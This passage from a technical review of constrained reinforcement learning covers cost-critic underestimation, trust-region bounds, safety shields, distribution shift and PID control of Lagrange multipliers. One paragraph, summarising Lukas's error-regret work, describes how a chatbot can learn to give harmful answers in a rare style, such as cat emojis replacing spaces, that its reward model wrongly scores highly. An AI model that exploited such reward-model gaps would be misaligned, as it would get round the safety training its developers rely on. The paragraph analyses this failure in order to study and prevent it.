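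Most agents in constrained reinforcement learning have a policy network, and the critic evaluates the actions that this policy takes rather than searching for the cheapest one. "Controlling Underestimation Bias" extends the argument to them with a result from TD3, a 2018 algorithm that trains a policy and critics together. Suppose the agent is over budget and takes a small step to lower its cost. Let π be the policy it would reach with the exact critic Q, and π̂ the policy it reaches with the learned critic Q̂. On average over states,

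Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂).

The first inequality holds because the step to π̂ lowers Q̂ as much as possible, and the last because the step to π does the same for Q. The middle one is an assumption that the learned critic is not too high on average for π. If it holds, the critic underestimates the cost of the policy that the agent adopts. A critic trained to overestimate, like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, can violate the middle inequality, in which case the conclusion need not hold. The argument also requires that the agent is being trained to reduce cost. While λ is zero, the cost estimates do not affect the policy, so training does not favor actions with low estimates. In simulations, the critics of two standard algorithms did underestimate measured costs.

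### Low average error and high regret

A cost model trained on labels can fail in a similar way without any backups. Its developers would normally test it on data like the training data and accept it if the average error was low. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025), a post summarising a paper of the same main title that Lukas co-wrote for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, shows why this test is not enough for learned rewards. A learned reward function can have low error on its training distribution even though the policy that maximises it has high *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best policy, on a normalised scale. The paper calls this *error-regret mismatch*.

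For a given tolerance on average error and limit on regret, the paper defines a data distribution as *safe* if, for every reward function within the tolerance, the policy that maximises it has regret below the limit. A single counterexample makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

One encouraging theorem shows that if every combination of state and action has some probability in the data, a small enough tolerance makes the distribution safe, because the learned reward must then be so close to the true one that both have the same best policies. But the tolerance the paper can guarantee shrinks with the probability of the rarest combination. Realistic problems have so many combinations that some are bound to be extremely rare, which makes the required accuracy too high to achieve.

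If the tolerance is fixed in advance, the results are mostly negative. For any bad policy whose states and actions are rare in the data, the proof constructs a learned reward function that gives very high rewards to what this policy does and is correct everywhere else. The average error stays within the tolerance because the errors affect only rare states and actions, but the bad policy is now optimal under the learned reward. If enough bad policies have no states and actions in common, every data distribution is unsafe. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so with 1,000 such policies, at least one has a share of 0.1% or less.

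Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot trained to refuse requests for dangerous instructions. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one where a cat emoji replaces every space, and some styles will hardly appear in the training data. A reward model can score harmful answers in a rare style highly with almost no effect on its average error, and the chatbot may then learn to answer in that style. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting version, but the paper proves that the same failure can occur despite this penalty if the starting version is unlikely enough to give bad answers.

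The same problem can arise with costs, as in this example, which is not from the paper. Suppose a cost model scores 100 routes to a goal, all equally common in its test data. Half of them cross a hazard and cost 1, and the others cost 0. The model is right about 99 routes but predicts a cost of 0 for one hazardous route, so its average error is 0.01. If that route is also the shortest, a policy that picks the shortest route with a predicted cost of 0 takes it every time. The true cost is then 1 per trip, a hundred times the average error. Raising the Lagrange multiplier does not help, because the predicted cost it multiplies is 0.

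The factor of 100 comes from how often the policy takes the route compared with how often it occurs in the data. If π(x) and D(x) are the probabilities of case x under the policy and in the data, then

average error under π ≤ max_x [π(x)/D(x)] × average error under D.

A low test error therefore limits the harm only as long as the policy does nothing much more often than the data did.

The theorems apply less directly to costs than the illustration suggests. For a fixed λ, the reward minus λ times the learned cost is a learned reward, so the same definitions fit, but regret then measures the loss in this penalised reward, not how far the agent exceeds its cost budget. The proof also relies on reward functions with very high values in the wrong places, whereas a cost model that never outputs a negative number can overstate the penalised reward by at most λ times the true cost of a case.

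Lukas calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use, and notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. How often training produces such harmful errors is an empirical question. The paper gives an exact test for unpenalised learning, a set of linear inequalities that a data distribution satisfies if and only if it is safe. Computing the inequalities requires the true reward, which is unknown when people want to learn it, so the test is practical only in toy examples.

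### How far one update can exceed the budget

If the danger comes from a policy moving away from its data, one remedy is to limit how far each update can move it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CPO, proves an upper bound on how far the cost can exceed its budget under such a limit.

Suppose the current policy π_k has collected a batch of episodes, and the algorithm is considering a new policy π. The *cost advantage* A_C(s, a) is the advantage under π_k with cost in place of reward. The cost of the new policy is exactly

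J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

if the average is over the states and actions that π itself would encounter. No data exist yet for those states, so CPO uses the states that π_k visited and averages over the new policy's actions there. It accepts a new policy only if the resulting estimate is at most d.

The approximation is good if the two policies are similar. CPO therefore keeps their average *KL divergence*, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, at or below a limit φ (which Bharadhwaj and colleagues write as δ). The set of policies within the limit is the *trust region*. For the new policy π_(k+1), Achiam and colleagues prove that

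J_C(π_(k+1)) ≤ d + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The square root comes from a standard inequality that converts KL divergence into a difference in probabilities. With φ = 0.01, the new policy can shift at most about 7% of its probability to other actions, averaged over states. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² appears because a small change in behaviour can lead the agent into different states for the rest of the episode, and costs can accumulate in all of them.

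With φ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the extra term is 0.141 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. The usual budget in simulations is 25. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, and even the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode is at most 1,000. The bound is therefore higher than any cost the agent could incur. To reduce the extra term to 1 with the same γ and ε, φ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues chose the trust region partly because a stricter update that guaranteed every policy met the budget would take impractically small steps.

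The bound still shows what makes an update risky. Quartering φ halves the extra term for a given ε, while lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces it from 1,400 to about 13, so long horizons are a much greater problem than moderately large steps. The extra term does not grow with the number of updates, because each update starts from a new measurement of the policy's cost. This holds only if the algorithm can find a policy that meets its conditions, which may be impossible if π_k is already far over budget.

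The proof also assumes exact cost advantages, whereas in practice a learned critic estimates them. If the estimates are too low by 0.1 on average, a policy can pass the check while its true cost is higher by another 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Bharadhwaj and colleagues include this error in their version of the bound, for a limit χ on the probability of failure:

P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2φ)γε/(1 − γ)².

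The term ζ is the error from measuring the old policy's failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and Δ is the critic's average overestimation. A positive Δ tightens the bound, and a negative Δ, which means the critic underestimates, loosens it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues define Δ for actions drawn from the old policy. But the update favours actions with low estimated cost, so a critic that overestimates on the old policy's actions may overestimate less, or not at all, on the new policy's actions.

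"Controlling Underestimation Bias" proves another variant of CPO's bound, for a method that adds an artificial cost to states resembling earlier unsafe ones. This variant subtracts the expected discounted total of the added cost from CPO's bound. With the settings above, that total would have to reach about 1,400 to guarantee that the policy stayed within budget.

### ProSh: a guarantee that depends on the critic's error

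*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a safety filter, often called a *shield* in research on formal guarantees, whose guarantee includes the critic's error but needs no limit on the size of policy updates. Most filters accept or reject a single action, but ProSh changes the probabilities with which the policy chooses actions, so its guarantee is about expected cost. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy within a budget of 0.5 takes a risky action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5. A filter that always blocked the risky action would rule out this policy.

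ProSh uses a *backup critic*, Q_b(s, a), which estimates the lowest discounted cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent keeps a running budget x for future cost. The policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action, and the shield raises any share below Q_b(s, a) to that value. If the average share, after discounting, is within x, the shield leaves the probabilities unchanged. Otherwise, it mixes in the action with the lowest Q_b, with just enough probability to bring the average down to x. If even that action seems to need more than x, the agent takes it with certainty.

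Suppose the remaining budget is 5, and the safety model predicts an average cost of 8 for the proposed actions and 2 for the safest action. Ignoring one step of discounting, the shield gives the safest action a probability of one half, since ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5. If the safest action really leads to a cost of 4, the expected cost is ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, which exceeds the budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected discounted cost of any shielded policy is at most

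x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c),

where x₀ is the starting budget, γ_c is the discount factor for costs, and Δ now stands for the largest error of the backup critic in any state and for any action. The starting budget must be at least the estimated minimum cost. At each step, the shield uses one estimate for the current action and another for the next state. Each can be wrong by Δ, and adding up 2Δ per step with discounting gives the second term. If the budget is too small from the start, the limit becomes the estimated minimum cost plus 3Δ/(1 − γ_c).

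In the experiments γ_c was 0.995, so the second term is 400Δ. A critic whose error never exceeded 0.01 could still allow an excess of 4, when the budgets were 5 and 10. The cost model for the 100 routes had an average error of 0.01 but a largest error of 1. A backup critic with the same errors could allow an excess of 400, twice the highest discounted cost that an agent can incur at 1 per step. The guarantee depends on the largest error, so testing the average error is of very little use in assessing it.

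The backup critic can also underestimate costs, because it has to learn a minimum. ProSh's implementation builds on TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating rewards. Using the lower estimate for costs makes the underestimation worse. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reduce this effect by weighting the lower estimate by 0.75 and the average of the two by 0.25. If the two critics estimate 4 and 6, the target uses 4.25 instead of 4, which is still below the average of 5.

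Δ approaches zero only if the critic converges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite proofs of convergence for critics that store a separate value for every state and action, given enough exploration; for very large neural networks under restrictive training conditions; and for learning from fixed datasets as their size increases. None of these proofs guarantees a small Δ early in training. For future work, the researchers suggest a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

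Some of the theory holds however inaccurate the critic is. Adding the running budget to the state changes neither the cost nor the reward of a policy, and the extra cost from exploration noise has its own bound. If the agent replaces its action with an arbitrary one 1% of the time and each step costs at most 1, the noise adds at most about 134 to the expected cost at γ_c = 0.995. Whether the shield rules out the best policy depends on Δ. In deterministic environments, some shielded policy gets at least as much reward as the best policy within budget, but it may need a starting budget that is larger by an amount proportional to Δ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have no such result for stochastic environments.

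ProSh was tested on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs each. On two running tasks, it stayed within budget throughout. On two tasks in which a robot circled inside boundaries, it did so after a short initial period. On two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, it kept closer to the budget than every other method except one that earned almost no reward, but it earned less reward than CPO. These results are much better than one would expect from the bound. The experiments measured costs and rewards but not Δ, so they don't show whether the critic was accurate everywhere or its errors happened to do little harm.

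## Simulation experiments on cost errors and distribution shift

In a simulator, researchers can easily measure a critic's error by running a fixed policy for many episodes and comparing the average cost with the critic's prediction. Shiqing Gao and colleagues did this for two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. PID Lagrangian is a 2020 method in which the multiplier also responds to the current excess cost and to how fast it is growing.

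At points during training, the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. The critics' estimates were consistently below this average for both CPO and PID Lagrangian in the environments they plotted. The two algorithms enforce the budget in very different ways, so the error probably comes from their shared use of a cost critic that learns partly from its own predictions. This agrees with the proof that favouring low estimates leads to underestimation, but there may be other causes. A new network's estimates usually start near zero, so they would be too low early in training even if the policy ignored cost.

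### Extra cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues' remedy is Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), which raises cost estimates near states where the agent has recently incurred a cost. The agent stores these states in a memory, after compressing each one into a shorter list of numbers. At every step, it finds the ten stored states closest to its current state and computes an *intrinsic cost*

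c_I = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ)),

where the sum runs over the ten neighbours, l is the distance to each and ξ is 0.001. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, c_I is √10, or about 3.2. It is about 0.95 if they are all at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are at a distance of 1. The learner rescales these values and adds them to the critic's target, which becomes

y = c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′).

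The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured in recent episodes, and falls when it is above. MICE also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so that the extra cost eventually vanishes and the critic can converge to the true cost. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 at the hundredth update and below 0.01 at the five-hundredth. Taken literally, the formula removes most of the added caution fairly early in a long training run. The convergence proof relies on the extra cost vanishing, and also assumes that the critic is a table with an entry for every state and action, not a neural network.

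Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In four, a point robot or a car drove to goals among hazards or circled inside boundaries, and in the other four a robot ran under a speed limit. They added MICE to both CPO and PID Lagrangian, and trained each method six times for 10 million steps with a budget of 25. On the running tasks, the MICE agents stayed within budget throughout training. On the navigation tasks, they exceeded it much less than the standard methods and earned similar or higher rewards. Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed to avoid violations altogether, were about as safe but earned lower rewards. The results are given as learning curves without tables, so the size of the improvement is hard to measure precisely.

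MICE also brought the critic's estimates close to the measured costs. A simpler correction is to train two cost critics and use the higher estimate, the reverse of TD3's rule for rewards. In a comparison on two navigation tasks, Gao and colleagues found that this reduced underestimation but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining error to the two networks making similar mistakes.

To test whether simply raising the cost estimates would reduce violations, the researchers also replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the reward, and the agent violated its constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, though with six runs that difference could be due to chance. Constants may do poorly because they raise the estimates for braking and for full speed by the same amount. The agent then appears to be further over budget but is no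 better able to tell which action to avoid.

The memory cannot prevent a first accident because it contains only states where the agent has already incurred a cost. With fewer than ten neighbours, the agent could miss relevant unsafe states and violate its constraint more often. With more, it was safer but took longer to train.

### Estimates that are too cautious

*Safe But Not Sorry*, an AAMAS extended abstract by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), addresses the opposite error. It argues that a conservative critic, like that of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, can predict costs that are too similar for dangerous and harmless actions. Suppose a plain critic predicts a cost of 2 for steering left and 8 for steering right. If a conservative critic predicts 9.5 and 10, it still ranks the actions correctly, but the difference has shrunk from 6 to 0.5. The policy improves by following such differences,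 so it gets a much weaker signal about which action is safer.

Bethell and colleagues measured this on CarGoal2, a version of the car task with more hazards, by comparing a map of each critic's predicted costs with the true map. The mean squared error in the *gradient*, meaning the direction and rate at which cost changes, was 0.58 for a plain safety critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. Their method, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), had an error of 0.10, 83% lower than the plain critic's. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas (0.04, compared with 0.09 for the plain critic and 0.08 for USC), but it was poor at showing where the danger began.

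USC applies more caution where the critic is uncertain. For each stored transition, it estimates how much the critic's parameters would change if that transition changed slightly. A large value suggests that the rest of the data provide little information about that transition. USC gives such transitions more weight in a conservative penalty, and doubles the weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. It then moves the estimates for the most uncertain transitions towards those of similar transitions that the critic predicts with confidence.

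The sign in the published penalty formula is puzzling, because minimising the penalty raises the cost estimate for the logged action and lowers the estimates for randomly chosen ones. The conservative critic's penalty, by contrast, lowers the estimates for logged actions. Either the formula contains a misprint or USC's caution works differently from the description.

According to the abstract, USC reduces safety violations by about 40%. The table below gives the mean cost per episode, with the mean reward in brackets.

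| Task and cost limit | No constraint | Plain safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 1.05 ± 0.39 (6.57) | 1.02 ± 0.37 (6.60) | 1.03 ± 0.39 (6.56) | 0.96 ± 0.33 (6.55) |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 5.36 ± 1.47 (8.74) | 5.65 ± 2.00 (7.54) | 5.28 ± 1.44 (8.65) | 5.05 ± 1.27 (8.84) |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 9.50 ± 3.01 (6.20) | 5.96 ± 2.68 (5.12) | 5.57 ± 2.63 (5.48) | 6.01 ± 2.13 (6.38) |
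| CarButton2, 5.0 | 10.30 ± 3.32 (7.51) | 4.04 ± 4.46 (2.48) | 6.49 ± 3.19 (6.45) | 6.32 ± 2.23 (7.69) |
| FetchReach, 5.0 | 8.19 ± 7.70 (−4.36) | 3.18 ± 1.05 (1.98) | 3.91 ± 3.07 (−1.53) | 3.20 ± 1.11 (3.92) |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 21.82 ± 23.20 (5.71) | 0.32 ± 0.63 (3.19) | 2.71 ± 5.70 (4.13) | 0.20 ± 0.40 (3.76) |

Bethell and colleagues cite CarButton1 as their example of a cost reduction of nearly 40%. USC's mean cost on that task was 37% lower than that of an unconstrained agent (6.01 compared with 9.50). The other two safety critics had lower mean costs than USC there, and all three exceeded the limit of 5. Across the six tasks, USC's reductions relative to the unconstrained agent range from 6% to 99% and average 42%. USC had a lower cost than the plain safety critic on three tasks and a higher cost on the other three. It had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five.

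USC's ranges overlap with those of every other method in the table on every task. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference between the means, especially if the ranges describe variation between episodes, but it makes small differences, such as that between 5.05 and 5.28, hard to interpret. USC's mean was within the limit on only two of the six tasks.

USC's better-supported advantage is that it gives up less reward. On CarButton2, the agent with the plain critic kept its mean cost below the limit but earned a reward of only 2.48. USC earned 7.69, slightly more than the unconstrained agent, but its cost exceeded the limit, so USC and the plain-critic agent made different trade-offs between reward and cost. On all six tasks, USC's cost was lower with its correction of uncertain estimates than without it.

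The link between accurate gradients and good behaviour is weaker than Bethell and colleagues suggest in their abstract. On CarGoal2, the only task for which they report gradient errors, the conservative critic's error was more than three times the plain critic's, yet the agent using the conservative critic had a slightly lower cost and a higher reward. Gradient error may still be a useful warning sign, but a single task with wide ranges doesn't establish that it predicts performance.

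MICE and USC both raise cost estimates selectively. The experiments with constants and conservative critics suggest that this matters because an agent can handle overestimates near a hazard better than overestimates across the whole floor, which make every location unattractive.

### When the policy moves away from the critic's data

Distribution shift can cause either kind of error, and it arises in three ways. The policy can change until it reaches states that are rare in the critic's data, training can move from a fixed dataset to live interaction, or the environment can change so that the same action has a different result. These shifts can occur together, but they need different remedies.

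In all reinforcement learning, the policy changes during training. MICE handles this by filling its memory with unsafe states from the previous policy and keeping each new policy close to that one, so that the stored states remain relevant to what the agent does next. But a policy that has learned to avoid hazards produces few new examples of them. If the memory holds only recent examples, it may empty while the agent is behaving well, and a later policy could drift back towards the same hazards.

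Gao and colleagues argue that the memory helps prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations it no longer encounters. They cite a 2016 study in which agents periodically returned to states they had previously learned to avoid. How well MICE prevents forgetting over a long training run probably depends on how much of its older memory it keeps.

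Another solution is to store safe and unsafe experiences separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of future steps. The critic trains on data from two stores, one for transitions that remain safe over that period and one for those that contain or lead to a violation. They are kept separate because unsafe events become rarer as the policy improves.

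Unsafe examples can become scarce in training batches as the agent improves. If 10% of the agent's experience is unsafe, a random batch of 64 transitions contains about six unsafe examples. If the share falls to 0.1%, only about one batch in 16 contains any. Drawing half of each batch from the unsafe store fixes the shortage, but without a correction it also makes the critic overestimate risk. A classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases would predict a 50% risk for a state whose true risk is 0.1%, if the state's features gave no further information. A filter with a fixed threshold would then reject many harmless actions.

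The policy update can also account for missing data. *SHAPO* (2026) observes that uncertainty about a network's parameters is largest where the current policy has produced little data. Its method, Sharpness-Aware Policy Optimization, calculates each policy update at slightly altered parameters, which makes the update more pessimistic about that uncertainty. In its experiments, applying this technique to the policy made more difference to safe exploration than applying it to the critic. Improving the critic is therefore only one way to deal with the shift, and may sometimes be less effective than changing the policy update.

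### When recorded data give way to live data

A critic trained on recorded, or *offline*, data can learn about accidents without the agent causing new ones. But problems arise when the agent begins to act for itself, as *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes for ordinary reward critics. The agent enters situations that the recordings do not cover, where its value estimates can be very inaccurate, and updates based on those estimates can ruin a policy that was good at the start. The shift can be especially severe if the recordings come from a single policy, because even a small change in behavior takes the agent outside them.

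Errors in cost estimates can make an agent too cautious. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a policy and its critics on recorded data, then continued training them in the simulator. On BallCircle, a task with a cost limit of 20, the cost stayed far below the limit, but the reward was low and hardly improved. An agent that started with random networks did better.

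Chen and colleagues trace this partly to the cost critic. Most actions in the recordings had a cost of zero, so the critic predicted very low costs for familiar actions. Offline training also raises the cost estimates for unfamiliar actions to keep the policy from relying on guesses. Both effects favour the old behaviour, even when an unfamiliar action would be safe and earn more reward. A Lagrange multiplier that did not suit the pre-trained policy made the problem worse.

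Their method, Marvel, therefore adjusts the critics before live training starts. It keeps the offline policy fixed and retrains both critics on the same recordings, without the penalty on unfamiliar actions. It also adds a small term that raises the estimates where the policy is undecided between actions. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining error, averaged over what the policy does:

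error after K rounds ≤ √(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᴷ × initial error.

C is the largest ratio between how often the policy encounters a case and how often the case occurs in the recordings, and ε is the approximation error. With γ = 0.99, the second term, which reflects the old penalty, falls to about 5% of the initial error after 300 rounds of retraining. The first term does not shrink with more rounds, so retraining cannot make up for cases that the recordings barely cover. If C is 100 and ε is 0.0001, the first term equals 10, a substantial error for discounted costs that cannot exceed 100.

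With this adjustment and a faster rule for changing the multiplier, the BallCircle agent found a much better policy within a few updates of three live episodes each, and stayed within the limit. But after the adjustment, estimates for unfamiliar actions tended to be too optimistic. Chen and colleagues consider this useful early in live training because it encourages exploration. That is reasonable in a simulator, but if the optimism extends to costs, an agent on a real machine would go from being too cautious to underestimating costs.

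Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, instead keep using recorded data. Their method, RLPD-GX, starts mainly with recordings and gradually raises the share of live data to half, following an S-shaped curve. For example, if live data made up about 10% of each batch at first, it would make up 30% halfway through training and nearly 50% at the end. The method also starts with short, closely spaced sequences of frames and moves on to longer ones.

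A separate safety filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, as Dalal and colleagues' safety layer does, but it uses a fixed rule to determine which actions are permitted. The learner stores the executed action and considers only permitted actions when it calculates the value of the next state, which keeps live experience and value estimates consistent with the filter.

Cai and colleagues tested RLPD-GX on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 live steps per game. They scaled the scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1. RLPD-GX had a mean score of 3.02, 46% higher than the 2.07 of RLPD, the earlier method it builds on. The best competing method had a mean of 2.69 and a median of 1.23, almost the same as RLPD-GX's median of 1.25.

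Removing parts of RLPD-GX gives some idea of what each contributes. On six games, removing the gradual change in the data mixture lowered the score by 6% to 24%, and removing the filter lowered it by 18% to 40%. These figures measure success at the games rather than safety, and they are reported without uncertainty intervals. Scores also differ between experiments for unclear reasons. On Seaquest, a submarine game, RLPD-GX scored 7,245 in the main comparison and 3,062 in the comparison of safety methods.

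The safety result also comes from Seaquest, where the median time before the first violation was 9,634 steps for RLPD-GX and 4,156 for the best alternative, a classifier-based filter. But the RLPD-GX filter uses a rule that its designers supplied, so part of the difference may come from knowing the rule. Violations apparently still happened even though the filter enforces the rule at every step. This suggests that the test counted dangers that a rule about single actions does not prevent, such as entering a position from which every permitted action leads to harm.

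The conference version by Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) is titled *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*. Its proof shows that value estimates converge when the agent considers only permitted actions and every state has at least one, but it does not show that the permitted actions are safe. Proving their safety would be the hard part for a learned safety model, and RLPD-GX avoids it. Its experiments are therefore better evidence about how to combine recorded and live data than about how a learned cost critic performs during the transition from one to the other.

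### When the environment changes

A memory of past hazards is less helpful if the floor becomes slippery, because braking a metre before a hazard may be enough on a dry floor but too late on a wet one. The critic receives the same state and action in both cases. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) treats such changes as differences in a *hidden parameter*, a property of the environment that affects what happens next but that the agent cannot observe directly. Friction and the weight of a robot's load are typical examples.

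The method adds a safety term to the policy's objective and uses a shield that accounts for prediction error. The exact safety term is zero for every policy that never violates the constraint, so it doesn't change which of those policies earns the most reward. A learned estimate of the term could still penalise some safe policies more than others.

The method's shield uses *conformal prediction*, which sets a margin around a model's next prediction based on its past errors. Suppose the safety model predicts the car's position one step ahead, and the designer wants the margin to contain the true position 90% of the time. With 100 earlier prediction errors, the usual rule sets the margin to the 91st smallest. If that error is 20 centimetres, the true position should lie within 20 centimetres of the prediction in at least 90% of cases. The shield can then reject an action if any point within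 the margin would be too close to a hazard.

The calculation assumes that the old errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This generally fails in reinforcement learning, because each state depends on the one before. It fails even more clearly when the floor has just become wet, because all 100 earlier errors then come from easier conditions, so the margin is too small.

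*Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin according to recent mistakes. It keeps a working miss rate α_t and updates it by

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − m_t),

where α is the miss rate the designer will accept, η is a step size, and m_t is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, and every success raises it by 0.005. Two misses in a row reduce it from 0.1 to 0.01, so the margin grows to the largest of the 100 recorded errors. A third would take the rate below zero, and no finite margin would then be large enough. A shield would have to treat every action as potentially unsafe until some successes had brought the rate back up.

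The adaptive shield collects errors from live interaction during a warm-up phase before it starts to calculate its margin. This data is relevant, but the agent has no calibrated margin during the warm-up. The shield also adjusts late after each change in the environment, since the margin grows only after a prediction has failed. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the chosen rate even if conditions keep changing, but for a car near a hazard, the timing of the misses matters at least as much as their average rate. A long-run miss rate of 10% could still mean no misses for 900 steps and then 100 in a row after the floor became wet.

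Even with a reliable margin, a shield that predicts only one step ahead may react too late, as with the drifting spaceship.

### The limits of known costs

Most of these experiments rely on information that a real application would lack. When Gao and colleagues checked a critic against 1,000 episodes, each check could take a million steps, a tenth of a full training run. A simulator can do this easily, but a physical robot that takes 20 steps per second would need about 14 hours. Its policy could not change during that time, and any accidents counted in the check would be real.

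Exact costs also let researchers test explanations. Gao and colleagues could replace the intrinsic cost with a constant, keep the rest of the training the same and count the violations. With an unreliable cost signal, they could not have told whether the constant had changed the agent's behaviour or only the errors in the count. Simulation is therefore good for finding out whether a critic underestimates cost and whether a correction helps.

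Averages are much less informative about rare accidents. If an agent completes 1,000 independent episodes without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 0.3%. A critic that works in simulation also needs separate trials on hardware, because the simulator may leave out the conditions that cause failures.

The MICE experiments also idealised the cost signal. The environment returned every cost without noise, and the agent stored any state with a cost above zero. If a detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, an episode with 25 steps inside hazards and 975 outside would add about ten harmless states to the 25 dangerous ones. More than a quarter of the states in memory would then be harmless, and the intrinsic cost would steer the car away from safe parts of the floor.

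Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, since adding up several steps evens out individual errors. But if the cost critic estimated that future cost, the memory would omit the states whose cost the critic underestimated most. For settings such as autonomous driving, where accidents are too serious to risk, they also suggest building the memory from recorded data and correcting for the difference between the recordings and live use. MICE would then depend on how well the recordings cover the agent's later behaviour, the difficulty Chen and colleagues found with critics trained offline.

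## Simulation experiments on training instability

Even with exact costs from a simulator, a constrained agent's cost can swing above and below its limit throughout training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows this on DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot must press buttons among hazards.

The swings come from a delayed feedback loop. Each policy update changes the cost, which the learner measures over a batch of episodes before adjusting the multiplier λ a little. The new λ then affects behaviour only through further policy updates. In the ordinary Lagrangian method, λ is in effect a running total of past excess cost, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks just as the cost gets back to it. The high λ then drives the cost well below the limit, λ falls, and the agent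 starts taking risks again. Language-model training with a Lagrange multiplier contains the same loop.

### A toy case

The loop can oscillate even in a problem with one variable: maximise x subject to x ≤ 0. Here x is both the reward and the cost. The solution is x = 0 with λ = 1, the price at which a further increase in x costs exactly as much as it earns. With a step size of 0.1, the simultaneous updates are

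x ← x + 0.1(1 − λ),

λ ← λ + 0.1x.

Suppose x starts at 0.1 and λ at 1. After 16 steps x is back at the limit, but λ has risen to about 1.11, so x keeps falling and reaches −0.12 at step 32. At step 63 x is over the limit again, at 0.137. The distance of (x, λ) from the solution grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps.

Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop the oscillation. With steps of 0.01, one cycle takes about 630 steps, and the distance grows by about 5% in 1,000 steps. If the learner updates λ first and uses the new value to update x, the swings stop growing but never die out.

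A proportional term makes the multiplier λ depend on the current value of x as well as its history. The learner keeps the running total separately, as I ← I + 0.1x, and sets λ = I + x. λ is then high as soon as x exceeds the limit, and it drops as x falls. After 100 steps, the distance of x and I from the solution is about 1% of its initial value.

Swings are harder to damp in the toy case than in most real tasks. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the two updates together behave like a weight on a spring. Curvature in the reward and cost acts as friction and can make the swings die out. In the toy case the reward and cost are both linear, so the only friction comes from the proportional term.

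### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues' method, PID Lagrangian, uses a standard type of industrial controller with a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. After each batch, the learner computes

Δ = J_C − d,

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C),

I ← max(0, I + Δ),

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

The designer chooses the gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the ordinary Lagrangian update with step size K_I. The integral term is necessary because it keeps λ at the correct value when the cost stays exactly at the budget and the other two terms are zero. The proportional term provides the damping seen in the toy case. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is still within budget. It ignores falling costs because lowering λ in response would slow the improvement.

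Suppose the car's budget is 25, its average cost has just risen from 40 to 45, and the running total was 50. With K_I = 0.01 and the other gains at 0.02, the proportional, integral and derivative terms contribute 0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, so λ is 1.2. If the cost then drops to 20, λ falls at once to 0.55. With the integral term alone, λ would have fallen only from 0.70 to 0.65, and the penalty would have stayed high after the agent had corrected its behaviour.

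A large λ can also make policy updates too big. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the policy's objective by 1 + λ, which at λ = 9 gives reward a weight of 0.1 and cost 0.9. They did the same for the ordinary method, so this rescaling does not explain the differences between the two methods.

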